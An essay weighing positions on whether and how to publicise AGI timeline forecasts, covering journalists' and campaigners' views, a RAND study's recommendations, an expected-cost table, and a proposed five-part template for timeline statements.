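Editors can't check a forecast of AGI by 2030 against a paper, as they can a headline about a company's chemistry test, so people who propose rules for timelines disagree about whether to give the public dates at all. Some would stop repeating the dates that company heads give. Others want the public to hear that AGI may be near, even from people who are unsure. Some campaigners would drop dates and argue from what AI already does. Many forecasters would keep the dates but attach probabilities, definitions and a scored record of the forecaster's predictions.

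### Leaving out company leaders' dates

In early 2025 several prominent American journalists, including Ezra Klein, Kevin Roose of the New York Times, Casey Newton and Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker, urged other journalists to take AGI more seriously. Max Read replied in an interview with CJR that the best-known technology columnists at the biggest papers were already believers. He wanted reporters to stop saying that AGI is coming and to describe how people are building and using AI now. "You can drop AGI as a framework without saying that AI doesn't work," he said.

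Read had another reason, besides the fact that such talk helps fundraising. He thinks a small number of bosses, politicians and investors will decide whether AI replaces workers, and that they are excited because they have heard it will cut labour costs. Journalists still have some influence over these people, so a columnist who repeats a company's date may encourage an employer to cut jobs that AI can't yet do.

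The essay *AGI Hype* makes a similar argument about policy by comparing four cases, in which governments write rules for either AGI or present-day AI, and AGI either arrives or doesn't. If AGI arrives, nobody can say how either kind of rule will affect the industry. If it doesn't, rules for present-day AI will limit the companies' power, while rules for AGI will leave them free to profit from ordinary products. Companies therefore do best when governments concentrate on AGI and neglect copyright, algorithmic transparency and the concentration of power.

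This assumes that governments have to choose, but a law requiring outside testing can cover both a present-day model and a more powerful successor. Dario Amodei's proposals of November 2026 included such a law. The essay is more convincing when it says that outsiders can study a speaker's incentives but can't know whether the speaker is sincere.

Critics of short timelines were already arguing in 2019 that forecasts were distorted because grand promises attract money. One of their examples was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain within ten years. The EU later chose the Human Brain Project as a flagship with a planned budget of about €1 billion, but no such simulation existed by 2019. In a survey that year, 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, which the critics took as a sign of how far the distortion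 had spread.

Others replied that incentives could explain long timelines just as well. Researchers who had lived through an AI winter feared losing their funding if the excitement collapsed, so they had reason to call AGI distant. Universities and think tanks also gain when a new technology seems dangerous enough to require their advice. The ten-year period in the executives' forecasts doesn't end until 2029. One participant who had sympathised with the critics admitted six years later that the industry's enthusiasts had been right about the direction, whatever their motives.

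A reader of Benjamin Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* proposed treating the dates given by company heads as "a weak data point" and relying on outside experts. To show that experts are more cautious, the reader cited a survey in which they gave a 50% chance of AI automating all human jobs by 2116. But the date in the same survey for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, so the reader had picked the later of two answers.

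Ignoring company heads altogether also has a drawback, because they have seen models that nobody else has. In Todd's comparison, they were only slightly too optimistic, while many cautious forecasters expected much slower progress than occurred. When a reader raised a similar objection to *AGI Hype*, its author replied that governments might well find AGI likely after weighing research from across the field, but should not rely solely on what the industry tells them. This rule is weaker than Read's and easier to defend. A reporter could follow it by printing a company head's date only alongside an outsider's estimate and the evidence for each.

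### Saying that AGI may be near

Hashim, in *The media reckons with AGI*, took the opposite view in December 2024. He recalled that in 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human-caused climate change had begun and could be catastrophic. In Hashim's account, journalists spent decades giving both sides equal weight, so the public and politicians took the problem less seriously than they should have. He feared journalists would make the same mistake with AGI.

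Hashim accepted that the people predicting AGI "could be wrong", as others had been before. He thought the possibility was serious enough to discuss anyway, because otherwise a few companies would make decisions for everyone. He asked newsrooms to stop dismissing talk of AGI as a marketing stunt, to expand their coverage of AI, and to examine what a world with AGI could or should look like. Reporters could ask, for example, how the police and the military would use it.

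The climate comparison helps explain why delay is harmful but exaggerates how much experts agree about AGI. Hansen could point to measured temperatures and an understood physical cause, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether current methods can produce AGI. Hashim also reported that many people at AI companies expected AGI within two years. Those two years have now passed, and AI still learns poorly on the job. Hashim also has a stake in the matter because he edits an AI publication and works for Tarbell, which funds AI reporting.

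A more damaging objection is that warnings may strengthen the companies they are about. Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026) that people who wanted to slow AI had sped it up by announcing that AGI was near. He wrote that they gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to national survival. His main example is a dispute between Amodei and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human control, and Hegseth turned to Sam Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes.

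Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive, and he cites no document or official. Existing AI could also be used for surveillance and drones, so Hegseth had reason to want the models whatever he believed about AGI. The companies also did not depend on warnings for publicity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, as Sarma and colleagues note, before the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in AI training.

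Marcus's argument is still a serious one for anyone who plans to warn the public, because a government that hears only that AGI is near may decide to get it first. Hashim would answer that silence leaves the same decisions to the companies. Both men want society to prepare, and Marcus thinks even 10 to 20 years would not be much time.

### When early preparation is worth its cost

People who want early warnings usually argue that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues examined this argument in a study that RAND, an American research organisation, published in April 2026.

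They first set out the case for assuming that AGI is near. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff and testing laboratories that are useful anyway.

They object first that the money and staff could be used for other things. Hasty rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, restrict open-source developers and block defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. And if the imagined disaster is large enough, the argument can justify almost any spending.

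Sarma and colleagues put no numbers on these costs, but a calculation with invented ones shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit and being unprepared when AGI arrives causes a loss of 20. If the chance that AGI arrives in the period is p, a government that does nothing has an expected loss of 20 × p. If preparation always prevents that loss, it is worthwhile when 20 × p is more than 1, or when p is above 5%.

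If preparation works only half the time, the government pays 1 unit and still has an expected loss of 10 × p, so preparing now is worthwhile only when p is above 10%. Preparation may also do harm, for example by delaying useful medicines. The table counts that harm as 3 units, which society bears whether or not AGI arrives.

| Preparation | Expected cost of preparing | Worth it if the chance of AGI is above |
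|---|---|---|
| Always works, no harm | 1 | 5% |
| Works half the time, no harm | 1 + 10p | 10% |
| Always works, harm of 3 | 4 | 20% |
| Works half the time, harm of 3 | 4 + 10p | 40% |

People with very different forecasts can therefore agree on some measures and disagree on others. Ege Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an explosion in AI progress within three years, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If both accepted these invented figures for that event, both would support harmless preparation that always works, but only Kokotajlo would support harmful preparation that works half the time.

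The same calculation can include Marcus's worry. Suppose the chance of AGI is 20% and harmless preparation works half the time. The expected loss is 4 from doing nothing and 3 from preparing. But if the public warnings needed to win support for preparation also speed up development and raise the chance of AGI to 30%, the expected loss from preparing rises to 4 (1 for the preparation itself and 3 for the remaining risk), which is no better than doing nothing.

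The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. Someone who puts the loss from being unprepared at 20,000 instead of 20 should pay for fully effective preparation even if the chance of AGI is only 0.005%. The argument can justify almost anything if the assumed loss is large enough, so anyone who uses it should say how large a loss they are assuming and how they arrived at it.

The table compares preparing now with never preparing, but a government can often wait and prepare later. To decide whether to wait, it needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive before it could be ready. Some preparations take too long to be useful on a very short timeline. A testing laboratory that takes four years to build can't help if AGI arrives in three. Very short timelines raise the chance of a loss and lower the chance that slow preparations will prevent it, so they favour measures that a government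 can carry out quickly.

### Arguing from present evidence

Other people who want governments to act think dates weaken their case. If a campaigner says AGI will arrive by 2027 and it doesn't, opponents can use the miss to discredit an otherwise sound warning. Marcus fears that people who have heard too many early alarms will ignore the warning "when true AGI does arrive". No published experiment has tested this with AGI dates, but the tornado studies make it plausible.

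The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, argues that new timelines rarely change what anyone should do. On this view, the risk has for years been high enough to justify a pause, and moving the expected date from 2028 to 2031 doesn't change that. A plan that has to change with every new forecast was probably too fragile already. The leader also argues that talk of dates frightens newcomers and invites them to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

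The same argument also counts against abandoning good projects because of a median date. Suppose a campaign will reach full strength in 2029, and its organiser, who gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2031, is considering a switch to a worse project that finishes sooner. On the invented forecast in the opening section, which has that median, there is a 63% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2029. Whatever the campaign achieves before AGI arrives also has value, even if the campaign never finishes.

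A forecaster who disagreed replied that people who have followed AI for years may not need another forecast, but most officials have never accepted that powerful AI could arrive within a decade. According to the forecaster, work based on data has persuaded some of those officials to pay attention. The forecaster added that specific dates can also help people who feel that AI is vaguely inevitable and that they can do nothing about it.

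The case for a pause also depends more on timelines than its supporters suggest. If dangerous AI is two years away, pausing now means giving up a few years of useful products to avoid a disaster, but if it is thirty years away, it could mean giving up decades of them. Someone who already thinks the danger is very high may accept either loss, but a doubtful official will want to know which is more likely.

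Relying on present evidence has another weakness when AI improves quickly. A description of what AI could do in mathematics in early 2026 would not have prepared anyone for what it could do by September. To warn people in time, a campaigner would have had to point to a trend and say it might continue, which is a forecast even without a date.

Ben Landau-Taylor goes further in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* and finds "no firm ground" for predicting how long the technology will take. A reader who expects AGI fairly late called this a bad argument because it demands proof from only one side. A government that refuses to forecast and makes no preparations is still acting as though AGI were far away.

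### Publishing probabilities and a record

In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a fuller timeline than most. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gave his most likely year, 2031, so readers could see that it differed from his median.

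Alexander then gave his reasons. He thinks AI is already clever enough for most office work but gets confused, lacks awareness of its situation and makes things up. Judging by tests of how long a task AI can complete, he thinks these faults are shrinking quickly. In his view, AGI would come earlier if AI sped up its own development, and later if computing power ran short or AI could not learn continuously. He leaves some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

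Alexander also distinguishes what AI can do from what employers use it for. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing at least half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. One reader missed this distinction and argued that if AGI arrived in 2027, office employment would be collapsing by the end of that year. The reader offered a bet in which Alexander would win $3,000 or lose $1,000, which are fair odds for a 25% chance. But employment could stay high for years after AGI arrived, so Alexander could lose the bet even if AGI came in 2027.

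A detailed forecast can still be poor. Sarma and colleagues warn that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it is a single event that hasn't happened. Someone who predicts next year's AI test scores well may be bad at predicting AGI. Stating a probability can also make a guess look like a measurement, and newspapers may leave the probability out, as they did when they reported the dates in *AI 2027*.

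The study proposes scoring forecasters on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead. It cites an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Evidently, a good record on elections or wars doesn't guarantee a good one on AI, which is a reason to score AI questions separately.

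Company staff's best evidence may be secret, and some safety researchers worry that explaining why they expect AGI soon would show others how to build it. Both groups can still publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their view rests on information they won't share, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust.

### Planning without a reliable date

The RAND study accepts parts of all these positions. Sarma and colleagues don't endorse any date for AGI. They think individual estimates of when it will arrive are too unreliable to plan around, but that governments should take the general shift toward earlier dates seriously. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, for example, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

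They describe the methods behind these estimates as immature. Small teams or single authors built the most influential models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. One such model, Biological Anchors, compares the computing power needed to train an AI with that of the human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, so choosing a different one can greatly change the forecast date of AGI.

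The tests that forecasters use to track progress also become less useful over time. GPT-3 scored about 43% on the multiple-choice test MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only when the company announced a new model's results. This is a reason to be cautious about the high scores described earlier. But AI has since solved open problems that had no answers to copy, so prior access can't explain most of its progress in mathematics.

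Sarma and colleagues rated six kinds of evidence about timelines by how consistent and independent they are.

| Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High |
| Investment in AI | High |
| Shift toward earlier forecasts | High |
| Continued gains from scaling up models | Medium |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low |

The high rating for investment is hard to reconcile with the study's passage on reflexivity, where Sarma and colleagues accept that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent. They add that pessimistic forecasts may make people complacent, and that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks, so they may all make the same mistake.

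If bold forecasts bring in money, the money is not independent evidence that the forecasts are right. Suppose a company head predicts AGI by 2030, investors give the company $50 billion, and a forecaster cites the $50 billion as a reason to expect AGI by 2030. The forecaster has partly counted the same prediction twice. Computing power is better evidence, because more of it can improve models regardless of what its buyers believed, but investors paid for much of it in the hope that such forecasts were right.

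The study recommends using forecasts as scenarios. Military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because an attack is plausible and would matter a great deal. Governments could likewise plan for AGI in 2029, AGI in 2045 and a long stall, starting with measures that help in all three, such as hiring technical experts, testing models and tracking their abilities. Deciding whether to take expensive measures still requires a probability estimate, as the table of costs shows.

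Sarma and colleagues also match the timing of each policy to the evidence for it:

- Security measures should respond when someone demonstrates a dangerous ability, before companies sell it widely.
- Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts show, because stopping and starting is costly.
- Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments have to build the benefit and retraining systems in advance.

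They want officials to choose triggers for reassessing their plans. If AI can complete software projects that take people several weeks, or substantially automates more than half of AI research, officials should question any plan that assumes AGI is far away. The study warns against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI had already passed professional examinations without much change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

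The example about research is too vague to work as written. AI writes most of the leading companies' code but doesn't direct their research, so two officials could disagree about whether the trigger has been met. A government would also have to name who decides and set a deadline for their report. Otherwise, busy officials could easily do nothing when a trigger calls only for reassessment.

Another recommendation, from Sarma and colleagues, is to make conditional forecasts, such as the chance of AGI by 2030 with and without limits on the training of new models. A minister could compare the two figures to judge whether a new law would lower the chance, which they couldn't do from a single forecast of 20% by 2030.

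The study's four human authors gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which drafted most of the text, and then checked and revised the drafts. The drafts contained invented references, outdated facts and overconfident claims, and each author checked every reference before publication. They saw no sign that the errors favoured one side. But the models' makers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all have an interest in how people think about AGI, and a slant in emphasis is harder to catch than a false reference. The authors describe the process in detail, which at least lets readers take this into account.

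### A form for a timeline statement

A public timeline needs five parts so that listeners can judge it and check it later: a definition of AGI, a probability for each of several dates, the basis for the estimate, the speaker's interests, and what would change the speaker's mind. Suppose the head of an AI company tells an interviewer, "AGI is only a few years away, and nobody is ready." The table rewrites this claim to include the five parts, using invented details.

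| Part | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|
| Definition | By AGI I mean one AI system that can do 90% of office occupations as well as a typical worker, after a month of training on the job. A panel that no AI company pays should decide whether it exists. |
| Probability by date | I give it a 15% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 75% by the end of 2045. |
| Basis | AI can complete longer software tasks every year, and I expect other office work to follow, though that is partly a guess. About a third of my confidence comes from unreleased models. My 20 scored forecasts about AI have an average Brier score of 0.19, where always saying 50% would score 0.25. |
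| Interests | I own shares in my company, which is raising money this year. |
| What would change the estimate | If no AI can keep a small firm's accounts for three months without correction by the end of 2027, I will move my 50% date to about 2038. If one can do it by June, I will move it to 2030. |

Few interviewers will allow that much time, so a speaker could give a shorter version, such as "I think there's a 50% chance that AI will be able to do nine in ten office jobs by the end of 2033, and a 15% chance by 2028. My company gains if you believe me." The speaker can publish the rest and tell the interviewer where to find it.

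Unlike the original, the rewritten claim gives listeners something to check as early as 2027. It is also less alarming, which may be why company heads seldom volunteer such details.

None of the four camps would accept the whole form. Read would object to printing the forecast because it still uses the term AGI and helps the company raise money. The disclosure of interests would not satisfy him, and the experiment with jars of coins suggests that listeners would not discount the forecast enough.

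People who want the public to hear that AGI may be near could accept every part of this forecast but would dislike its emphasis on 2033. They would put 2028 first and explain what could go wrong if AGI arrived by then, because an official who remembers only the even chance by 2033 may postpone preparations that a 15% chance by 2028 would justify.

Campaigners who avoid dates would delete the row of probabilities and add the evidence of danger from existing models. They could keep the test with the accounts, because it describes something AI either can or can't do.

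Forecasters would like the dates and the scored record, but they would object that a third of the speaker's confidence rests on secret models. They would also want a separate probability for the case in which a new law halts training.
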